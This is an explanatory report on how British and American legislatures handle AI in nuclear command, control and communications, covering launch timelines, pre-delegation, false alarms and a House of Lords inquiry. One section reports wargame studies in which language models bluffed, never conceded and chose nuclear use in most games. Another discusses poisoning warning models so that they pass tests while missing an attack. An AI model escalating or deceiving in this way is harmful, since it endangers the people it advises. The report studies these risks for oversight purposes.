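# How legislatures take up artificial intelligence and nuclear risk

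## How nuclear weapons are commanded, and where artificial intelligence enters

Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons has a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, made up of the people, procedures, sensors and links it uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. Much of the equipment dates from the Cold War. Governments are now replacing it, at a time when artificial intelligence (AI) has become useful for several NC3 tasks, such as finding patterns in sensor data or condensing many reports into one.

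In Britain and the United States, legislators have held inquiries, questioned ministers and officials, and drafted bills on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, and the US Congress has written a policy on it into law. Former presidents, prime ministers and defence ministers have encouraged them. Most of the debate is about which steps between warning and launch a machine may carry out.

The American system is the best documented. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes two competing demands on it. The military must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and it must never launch by accident or without that order. Only the president can give the order. Advisers may counsel him, but they must then transmit and implement his decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's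 *Defense Primer* (2024). About 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support him, by an estimate in the Service's *Defense Primer* on NC3 (2025). The Congressional Budget Office expects maintaining and modernising them to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

### One imagined alert

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs, minute by minute, what would happen if Russia fired a large salvo of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the procedure in more detail, based partly on interviews with a former head of the nuclear forces.

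The first stage is early warning, the satellites, radars and analysis used to detect and assess a possible missile attack. About a minute after launch, infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket motors. The data go at once to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, and to the war room in the Pentagon. An AI model could then classify the signal as a missile plume or a harmless source of heat or light. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks that faster pattern recognition might give leaders more time. She also points out that a model might report an attack that is not happening, and that nuclear crises have been so rare that developers have little data on them for training models.

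Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that the public does not know how any specific nation uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. The closest example he cites is from outside nuclear command, an AI-enabled system for ordinary air surveillance over Washington that the Pentagon announced in 2023.

By the fourth minute, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. They do not yet have data from ground radars, which first detect the missiles in mid-flight, ten minutes or more after launch. When the radar data arrive, analysts compare them with the satellite data under a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles. AI could combine the two data streams and produce a single assessment sooner.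 However, the rule protects against error because radars and infrared satellites tend to fail for different reasons, and a single model that processed both streams before any analyst saw them would create a shared point of failure.

No state has publicly confirmed such a use either. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that, judging by open sources, Russia and China seem to be rapidly integrating AI into their command systems, including nuclear ones (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He gave no example, and Lin's more cautious statement came two years later.

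If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between the fourth and the ninth minute and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. In Blair's account, the commander of STRATCOM then has about a minute to describe the threat, set out the options and their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and make a recommendation. Other advisers speak only if the president asks for their views, and some may not join the call in time. The options come from the "black book", a set of prepared strike plans that a military aide carries in a briefcase near the president. Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense for a quick decision, and planners cut it down to something one former aide likened to a diner's breakfast menu. The president may also ask for a plan not in the book. STRATCOM can plan a small strike fairly quickly, with lawyers reviewing it, but in a crisis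 it would not have time to plan one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives.

This step is the natural place for decision support, which is software that sorts information or proposes options for a person who then decides. It might draft strike plans, estimate casualties or put the whole situation on one screen. American officials have also been most open about this step. General Anthony Cotton, as commander of STRATCOM, said that the command will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, had already suggested better tools for presenting critical information to a president, though it did not specify AI. It is not publicly known whether any such tool is in service for nuclear decisions, although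 Messmer notes that armed forces already use decision support in other military work.

If the president decides to strike, he tells the Pentagon war room, where officers challenge him to prove his identity. He reads a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit", which identifies him but does not unlock any weapon. The war room then writes an emergency action message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the chosen plan, launch time, authentication codes and missile unlock codes. AI could help route such a message through a damaged network or confirm identities. Lin suggests a similar identity check for guarding weapons, using software that recognises authorised staff by traits such as their gait. Nobody has confirmed that AI is used for either purpose in sending launch orders. People also make mistakes at this step. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted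 a practice launch order as a real one.

Launching the missiles takes several people. A squadron of 50 ICBMs has five crews of two officers each. Each crew checks the message against codes in its own safe, enters the plan and turns its keys, which counts as a vote to launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if three crews refused. Nobody can recall them after launch. A machine could in principle do all of this, but Lin knows of no serious proposal to entrust a computer with the decision to launch, and he calls the idea of a chatbot holding the launch codes a misleading caricature.

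### How many minutes are left

James Johnson told the Lords committee that a president has around 30 minutes to respond to a Russian ICBM and as little as 15 to respond to a submarine-launched missile. Those numbers are better read as flight times. In Blair's timeline, the first Russian warheads land 27 to 30 minutes after launch, and other people's tasks take up most of that time. The table starts from 27 minutes and subtracts the duration of each stage. The submarine column applies the same durations to a 15-minute flight, a case Blair did not work out.

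| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Missile from a submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time to the first impact | 27 | 15 |
| Detection, assessment, notification and briefing | −10 | −10 |
| Authentication, transmission and crew checks | −5 | −5 |
| Firing the ICBMs out of their silos | −5 | −5 |
| Left for the president to deliberate | 7 | −5 |

The seven-minute figure is Blair's. Other estimates differ, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Knight-Boyle reports an expert estimate of less than ten minutes from notification. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, allows two or three minutes at best after officers have worked out whether the alarm is false. The negative number means that the procedure takes longer than the time available. If officers reached the president in the fourth minute, the earliest Blair allows, the figure in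 the submarine column would be zero.

The strongest argument for using AI in detection and assessment is that it could give the president more time to decide. Based on the times in this table, a tool that shortened those steps by three minutes would give the president ten minutes instead of seven. But the president would gain that time only if he could trust the tool's report, because otherwise he would spend the three minutes checking it.

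### Launching before impact, and orders given in advance

The countdown matters because the United States keeps the option of launch on warning, which means launching after it detects an attack and before the attack lands. Officials often call this launch under attack. The option exists because missiles in silos can only be launched or left in place during an attack, while submarines at sea are hard to find and bombers can take off. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads are already landing, so they do not depend on a fast decision.

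Insiders have objected to the posture for decades. According to a critique from the Carter administration, published by the National Security Archive (2019), a president could decide on retaliation in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

Chambers and colleagues argue for keeping the option to launch on warning because an enemy who cannot count on destroying the ICBMs on the ground is less likely to try. They also argue that the president is under much less pressure than is usually assumed. He can always choose to wait, and across several administrations the United States has had a policy of not relying on launch on warning for deterrence. In their view, only a massive strike that looked likely to succeed against American forces would create real urgency, and they consider such a strike extremely unlikely. They add that operators caught every past false warning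 before it reached a presidential decision. Even if these arguments show that such an emergency would be rare, they do not show that a president would have more time to decide in one, and the study concedes that he would have "a limited number of minutes".

Lin concludes that the danger of a faulty AI assessment depends on a state's nuclear forces. A state without silo-based missiles has much less reason to act on a warning before it can confirm it. Britain has no such missiles, since it carries all its nuclear weapons on submarines. British and American legislators who ask about AI in early warning are therefore asking about rather different risks.

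An older way to save time is pre-delegation, in which a leader gives advance authority to launch to a subordinate or, in the extreme case, to a machine. Knight-Boyle traces the American record. In April 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 went further and let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. In January 1961 President Kennedy's security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

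From 1957 to 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had taken no part. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with President Lyndon Johnson recommended significant changes, and he made several. Later governments withdrew the remaining authorities one by one, apparently ending with the air defence commander's in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications had also made the practice less necessary.

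Furtherance was written as an automatic order, but officers would still have had to carry it out. The United States also developed a rocket in 1961 that, as Cortino and Murphy describe it, would have broadcast launch codes if leaders could no longer transmit orders. The best-known system of this kind is the Soviet Perimeter, usually called the "dead hand", which was meant to send a launch order after an attack had killed the leadership. Public accounts disagree on how much it left to people. "Dead hand" has since become shorthand for any automatic retaliation. Christopher King of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, who gave evidence to the Lords committee alongside James Johnson, granted that handing such a task to AI might strengthen deterrence for a while, but called the idea extremely dangerous. The history gives him some support, since the United States tried pre-delegation to trusted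 officers, with written limits, and gave it up.

### What "a human decides" leaves open

The usual answer to the dead hand is a human in the loop, a requirement that a person take a positive action before a system carries out a given step. The effect of the requirement depends on which steps it covers. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" appears to extend the promise to early warning and decision support. Britain has committed to maintaining human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, but its commitment does not mention informing decisions. Lin finds it unclear whether commitments of this kind cover the assessment of warning data, and Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework requires nuclear-armed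 states to keep a human in the loop.

Lin uses a thought experiment to show what a narrow reading of the promise to keep a human in the loop would permit. A fully automated chain takes raw data from satellites and radars and produces a confident recommendation for the president, who then says yes or no. This satisfies the promise, but the president's only information about the attack comes from the machine, so he has nothing to check the recommendation against. Automation bias makes his position worse, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

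If that chain were applied to the alert above, software would grade the warning as high confidence, estimate where the missiles will land, pick three options out of thirty and write a casualty figure beside each. No one would have given the software any authority, but a president with seven minutes would choose among those three and never see the other 27. Some of this happens now, with officers selecting the options. A president can ask an officer to explain the selection, but the internal workings of an advanced machine-learning model are generally beyond human comprehension, as Lin explains.

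Critics therefore often ask for meaningful human control. In this report, the phrase means that the person has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise, but states define it differently or not at all. Lin still prefers it to "in the loop", because a government that uses it has to spell out what the human is there to do. Judged by this report's definition, the American president in Blair's timeline has full authority but very little time, even without AI. Some of the problems that worry legislatures about machines in nuclear command may therefore predate AI.

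### What a legislature can do about it

Parliaments do not command nuclear forces. In Britain, the prime minister decides whether to use them. The US Constitution does not address the issue directly. As Brookings (2020) explains, it makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies and make rules for the armed forces. Legislators have several ways to shape the system around the decision.

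Legislatures can pass laws. Some are binding, while others only declare national policy, as Congress did on AI in the defence law for fiscal year 2025. Legislatures also control spending, so they can fund a new sensor or forbid spending on a purpose they oppose. They can hold inquiries too. In Britain, select committees take evidence and make recommendations, which the government must answer but need not accept. Congress holds hearings, and General Cotton's sentence about AI became public through testimony to the Senate. Members of the British Parliament can also put questions to ministers, who must reply but need not give an informative answer.

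Legislatures can also order the executive to report, and Congress has made particular use of this power. The Pentagon must send Congress an unclassified description of any new presidential guidance on using nuclear weapons. Every year it must also assess the budget for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and the resilience of NC3 to cyber attack. The defence law for fiscal year 2022 also required an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command systems.

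Secrecy hampers all these tools. A member who wants to forbid a use of AI has to describe it without knowing whether it exists. A committee can summon academics, but the people who know the system may not be free to talk about it, and ministers decline to discuss details. James Johnson told the Lords committee that world politics made it hard to speak candidly about AI where highly classified NC3 systems were involved. Secrecy can last for decades. Researchers published documents on the Furtherance orders in December 2012, 44 years after President Lyndon Johnson revised them, and much about pre-delegation remains secret.

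The same difficulty appears in the study by Chambers and colleagues, which Congress itself required. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of the benefits and risks of relying less on launch under attack. After a compromise with the Senate, section 1669 of the defence law for fiscal year 2019 instead required a more neutral study of options for giving the president more time. The findings were to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. The Institute for Defense Analyses finished the work in June 2019, but the cover prohibits further distribution except as the Pentagon directs.

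## The evidence on AI and nuclear escalation that legislators weigh

Legislators mostly have to judge AI in nuclear command without access to the secret systems. They can draw on two famous Cold War false alarms, fatal errors with conventional weapons, and a growing number of experiments in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play leaders or advisers in imaginary crises. The rest is mainly argument about what might happen.

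Most of the argument concerns inadvertent escalation, in which error, misreading or speed intensifies a conflict without either side intending it. Kimball (2026), in the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, lists the main ways AI might cause this. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that argues for limits on nuclear weapons, and he was addressing an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy. His list is a fair guide to what critics believe, but it is also advocacy, and he offers little evidence that any of these things has happened yet.

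### Less time, and too much trust in the machine

Kimball argues that AI will speed up military operations until people can no longer properly oversee the decisions or the plans behind them. He cites a 2021 prediction by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that AI would automate some of the steps between a sensor and a weapon, where data now passes from person to person. Messmer argues, by contrast, that AI in early warning could give leaders more time. Neither author offers measurements to support these claims.

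Both claims can be true, because they apply to different stages of a war. AI in a warning system can change how officers use the minutes they have, but it cannot shorten a missile's flight. Compressed decision time is a greater danger in the conventional fighting that might come first, and Lin considers nuclear war much more likely to grow out of such fighting than to start a conflict. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, he imagines an AI with authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites. If the other side relied on those satellites for both its nuclear and conventional forces, it could read the attack as a strategic threat. This AI would be outside nuclear command, so a law limited to nuclear command would not cover it.

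The evidence that automation bias affects nuclear decisions is weaker than its prominence in the debate suggests. Lin and Kimball both treat it as an established danger, but neither cites an experiment with officers or leaders. Lin's references for it are a page from the consultancy Deloitte and a *Forbes* article.

The nearest real cases come from conventional weapons. Messmer points to the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although human operators were in the loop. She also cites reports that Israel's Lavender system, which identifies targets, makes many errors and that its operators have too little time to check its results. These cases show that a person in the loop may fail to stop a machine's mistake, but not whether the operators trusted the machine too much or ran out of time. The distinction matters because better training might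 make an officer more sceptical but would not give a president more than seven minutes to decide.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a live computer in the American nuclear command system and caused a false alarm. Lin calls the mistake inexplicable. The alarm did not lead to a launch.

Lin argues that an AI assigned to combine all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains the same sensor readings an attack would produce, so someone can identify it only by checking other information. This argument is convincing for software that receives only the contaminated data, but less so for software with a separate connection to the radars and satellites, which could have compared the tape with their readings. The outcome would therefore depend largely on how engineers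 connected the system, which the public knows nothing about.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. In Messmer's account, the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. He also knew the system was new and relatively untested. He judged the alert false and did not report an attack. Unusual sunlight passing through clouds had triggered the alert. His superiors later reprimanded him for departing from protocol.

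Petrov relied on two things that were not in the sensor data: an idea of how a real attack would look and a distrust of his equipment. A programmer could write both into software, for instance as a rule that lowers confidence in a warning if it shows only a few missiles. But the programmer would have to think of the rule beforehand, and the next false alarm may look odd in some other way.

Critics of AI in warning systems often cite Petrov, and his case does show that a warning system can produce a specific, believable report of an attack from a cause its designers did not expect. But neither the American nor the Soviet system used machine learning, so the two alarms do not show how often a modern model would err. Nor do they show how often people would catch such errors, since another officer might have followed the protocol that Petrov broke. It is also unclear what his superiors would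 have done with his report, so the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence.

False alarms are a better reason for caution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program assesses the sky once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in every million assessments. That program would be very accurate, but it would still raise a false alarm about every two years. Since no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, every alarm it raised up to now would have been false. An officer who knew this would have good reason to doubt the next alarm, even if it was real.

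### Poisoned data, cyber attack and the search for hidden forces

The 1979 tape got into the system by mistake, but an enemy might try to do something similar on purpose. One method is data poisoning, tampering with the data a model learns from so that it later misclassifies new data. Kimball warns of this and adds that AI would give an enemy more points at which to attack a command system during a crisis. He cites no case of either kind of attack on a nuclear system.

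The possibility is still worth taking seriously for a general reason. As Lin explains, people can recognise a model's bad output only if they can test it against the truth. Engineers can test a warning model against missile tests and simulations, but not against a real nuclear attack. A model that an enemy had trained to miss one particular pattern might therefore pass every trial. An attacker could exploit this weakness, but the argument is not evidence that any attacker has the access to do so.

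A cyber attack could also cause escalation without affecting a nuclear system. Kimball says that the Pentagon plans to integrate its conventional and nuclear command systems. An attack on the conventional side could then be mistaken for the start of an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Specialists call this problem entanglement. It would exist without AI, but AI might make such attacks easier or more frequent. In a later editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that autonomous weapons could strike nuclear infrastructure and says that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. He gives no source for the claim about India, which is serious enough to need one.

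In the last pathway, conventional forces use AI to search for nuclear ones. Lin reasons that an enemy able to find submarines by combining AI with advanced sensors might be more tempted to strike first in the hope of disarming its opponent. Kimball extends the argument to nuclear forces on land and in the air. He adds that a state worried about losing its weapons might launch them early or build more of them.

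Neither author claims that anyone can yet use AI to find submarines. Lin discusses only what would follow if an adversary had that capability. However, a government that believes its submarines are exposed has the same reasons to build more weapons whether or not the technology works. The issue matters especially to Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all carried on submarines. A promise about who authorises a British launch would not stop another navy from looking for those submarines, and Lin doubts that anyone could verify an agreement to limit such uses of AI.

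### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the numbers in this debate come from experiments with language models. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the one that made headlines in early 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

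Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. It chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw verbal descriptions of these options, without numbers to rank them.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). A side threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

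The 95% figure describes two separate results that are easy to confuse. The headline of the King's College London press release *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and demonstrations. The release then quotes Payne using it for actual tactical use. Both results are in his paper, and the numbers happen to be the same. The rate for any single model was lower, because a game counted if either side used a weapon. Claude used one in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

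The rules of the game partly explain this. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A big enough territorial lead won the game, and civilian deaths didn't count towards the result. A model that made a concession would lose ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much, so it is less surprising that no model conceded anything. But the rules did not force the models to escalate. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back, and it lost every time it faced another model.

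A second rule added accidents, giving each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Models reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Two of these were accidents that befell GPT-5.2, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's charts include these accidents in the models' totals. Payne explains the accidents in his text, but a reader who saw only the charts would mistake them for deliberate choices. The objection has less force against his broader finding, since GPT-5.2 had itself chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one of the two cases.

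The effect of a deadline may be the result most relevant to nuclear command. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Still, a government that tested a model without a deadline could misjudge how it would behave in a crisis that had one.

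Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported similar results in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They tested five models, now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. Every turn, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The scenarios began with an invasion, a cyber attack or no incident. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Unlike Payne's players, these models were told that their actions had real consequences.

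### How far the results depend on the question

Two larger experiments show how much the answer changes with the set-up. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, and put every question to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that, according to Rivera and colleagues, was developing military decision systems for the US government.

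*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single move in a game, 30 times for each combination of model, language and scenario. The model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and launching always won the game. The instructions mentioned neither civilians nor morality, and they told the model that its leaders expected to win.

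All three of the 2026 experiments included GPT-5.2, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Play a full game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Play a full game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
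| Touchent | Make one move in a game that launching always wins | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |

Payne's 95% is a share of games, while the figures from Jensen and colleagues are shares of answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, and the decisions were independent, 47% of games would include at least one use. The difference in counting therefore explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it. Most of the rest presumably comes from the rules and the wording, and these experiments cannot show how a model would behave under the instructions a military command would write.

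Jensen and colleagues found that, depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers about escalation recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, nearly always as a threat. They worry that models that recommend threats so often could help make them seem normal. The rate averaged 31% when models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

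The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This matters for decision support even if the average answer is moderate. An adviser who ran the software once would not know that a second run might give a different recommendation, and a president with only a few minutes to decide is unlikely to request repeated runs. But Jensen and colleagues did not question human experts, so they cannot say whether a panel of officers would agree more often.

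Small changes in wording could have large effects. In Touchent's scenario where the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, without changing the military situation, the English rate rose to 93%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

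The main challenge to Payne comes from two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them choose their own aims. The players avoided war, although they held nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

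League and Dawson suspect that the goal written into a game drives escalation more than anything in the model does. Others blame the models' training texts, which contain a great deal of Cold War writing about coercion and deterrence. The Livermore games cannot settle the question because each version was run only a few times, and players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which may also have affected the results. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model, changing the goals and the menu separately. The experiment would be cheap, and its result would matter to anyone writing rules for military software. A command could do a lot by controlling the instructions it gives if goals cause the escalation, but careful instructions may not be enough if the cause is training.

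None of these experiments compares a model with people. Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024, when they gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the study offered no nuclear options, and the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. Payne calls the models significantly more aggressive. Even on his reading, the study compares readiness to use conventional force and provides no direct evidence about nuclear use.

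Payne acknowledges that the simulated war games differ from real nuclear command. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He thinks the games matter because models already advise human strategists. In these simulations the model's choice was final, while in a real command a person would read the recommendation and might reject it. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models' tendencies change the decisions people make. They also call for separate tests of any system in use, since its instructions, documents and tools could all alter its behaviour. The experiments are a good reason to test military software before using it, but until someone does that research, they are a poor basis for estimating the chance of nuclear war.

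### Which uses each side would allow

The case for AI begins with the fact that many of its uses would be ordinary. Lin points out that computers are already used throughout the nuclear enterprise and that machine learning is another way of programming them. Staff who write reports on nuclear weapons almost certainly use autocomplete, and nobody objects. Lin thinks the useful debate is about the wide range of uses between autocomplete and a launch decision.

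Some of those uses could strengthen human control. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously checks whether people who work with nuclear weapons remain fit to do so, based on factors such as debt, drug use and security violations. AI could sift the large amount of information this produces and flag worrying cases for a person to review. It could also predict when missile parts are about to fail and help early-warning officers resolve conflicting signals faster. Messmer hopes that it might help verify treaties too.

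Another argument for automation is that it may make a nuclear threat more believable, because people have less power to call the threat off. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest this effect. It gives governments a reason to want the loss of control that critics fear. Lin does not rely on this argument.

Lin proposes six conditions that make a use less risky:

- Mistakes would do little harm.
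- Companies already do something similar, so there is experience to learn from.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can check it against a clear truth.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Something independent of the AI can limit the damage if it fails.

Lin does not turn these conditions into a score, because they measure different things, but the more of them a use meets, the better the case for it. Predictive maintenance meets many of them. Early warning, where AI might give the president more time, meets few, because a mistake could be catastrophic, there is little time for review, and an attack can be fully confirmed only when it happens. Under Lin's conditions, the case is therefore weakest for early warning, the use with the greatest promised benefit, unless the AI works alongside the existing checks and officers can manage without it.

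Kimball considers a promise to keep a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and wants enforceable prohibitions. But he and Lin disagree about fewer uses of AI than their tone suggests.

| Use of AI | Lin | Kimball |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when parts will fail | Low risk | Raises no objection |
| Flagging concerns about staff | Could strengthen control | Raises no objection |
| Choosing targets for war plans in advance | Lower risk, since people have time to check | Would forbid it |
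| Assessing warning data | Could help, or could create false confidence | Only if physically disconnected from launch authority |
| Choosing targets during a war | Higher risk | Would forbid it |
| Deciding to launch | Absurd | Would forbid it |

Lin and Kimball disagree most clearly about war plans drawn up in peacetime. Lin thinks that planners with months to spare can check a model's choice of targets. Kimball worries that faster planning will itself weaken human oversight. That matters because an error that planners missed could stay in the black book and shape a president's options years later. Neither author has evidence on whether automation bias would cause planning staffs to miss such errors.

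The two are closer on early warning. Kimball's safeguard, physically disconnecting the software from the launch system, would prevent a false alarm from launching a missile automatically, but officers could still report the same false alarm to the president, who could then order the launch.

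## The British Parliament's inquiry and ministers' answers

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee took a stricter position than either Lin or Kimball. It wanted states to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications altogether. Taken literally, that would rule out even warning software physically separate from the launch system, which Kimball would accept. Ministers answered that British nuclear weapons would stay under human political control, however the armed forces used AI. Conservative and Labour governments have repeated that promise to Parliament several times since, but it was already policy before the inquiry began.

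### Who sat on the committee

The House of Lords set up the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, according to Computer Weekly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed it. It was a special inquiry committee, which the House appoints to study one subject and dissolves once it has reported. The committee worked mostly on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention.

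The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), the transcript of a session with a defence minister that September, lists 13 members as present. The chair, Lord Lisvane, belonged to no party and had spent six years in the 1980s as clerk of the Commons Defence Committee. Lord Hamilton of Epsom had been a Conservative defence minister. Lord Browne of Ladyton had been Labour's defence secretary and campaigns for fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways that error, cyber attack or unauthorised action could lead to nuclear use. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former professional head of the armed forces, declared advisory roles with three companies that have an interest in military AI. Lord Mitchell had a background in information technology. The other members were Lord Clement-Jones, the Bishop of Coventry,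 Baroness Doocey, Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, and Lords Fairfax of Cameron, Grocott, Sarfraz and Triesman.

The committee had plenty of defence experience, and its two specialist advisers were computer scientists. It spent little time on nuclear weapons. The session with its two nuclear witnesses accounted for six of the 190 numbered questions members had asked by the end of the September session, although at least one other witness raised the subject.

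### The session of 15 June 2023

Those specialists, James Johnson and Christopher King, gave evidence together by video. Lisvane began by asking whether combining AI with nuclear weapons introduced a completely new hazard. King told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that AI could bring the same faults to any weapon, including unpredictable behaviour and poisoned data, but that with nuclear weapons the consequences could be existential.

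Neither witness gave an example of poisoned data in a nuclear system, and nobody asked for one. Lord Fairfax, the next speaker, said the opening statements might already have covered his question, and the peers moved on to regulation. The committee later listed compromised training data among its reasons for a ban, so it would have been useful to know whether anyone had evidence of it.

King called pre-delegation extremely dangerous and thought the uncertainty far too great, though he understood why a government might be tempted to back up its deterrent with a dead hand as technology and relations between the powers grew more complicated. He suggested that the simplest argument for keeping people in control was avoiding extinction. He also argued that anyone deciding on a launch must have accurate information and as much time as possible, a condition that bears on everything ministers said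 later. This condition comes close to meaningful human control and requires much more than a human signature on the order.

King was just as worried about what an enemy might do with AI. An attacker could use it to hack an early-warning system or feed it convincing fake signals, so that officers believed a nuclear strike was coming. Because the technology is spreading widely, he thought a third party, or even a sophisticated non-state group, might try this. A government that suspected interference with its command system might also fear that it would soon lose the use of its weapons, and be tempted to fire them while it still could.

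A state could not prevent such an attack by keeping AI out of its own command system. Doing so might even make the state more vulnerable, since AI could help protect nuclear command against hackers, as Lisvane himself later told the House of Lords (2024). A ban on AI in nuclear command is a sensible response to some of King's worries, such as pre-delegation to a machine, but a poor response to this one.

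Johnson agreed about the dangers but thought countries would add AI to their nuclear systems anyway, to different degrees. He blamed the advantage of moving first and the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like threats to its rivals. He expected the speed of AI-enabled weapons to leave leaders less time to deliberate or calm a crisis.

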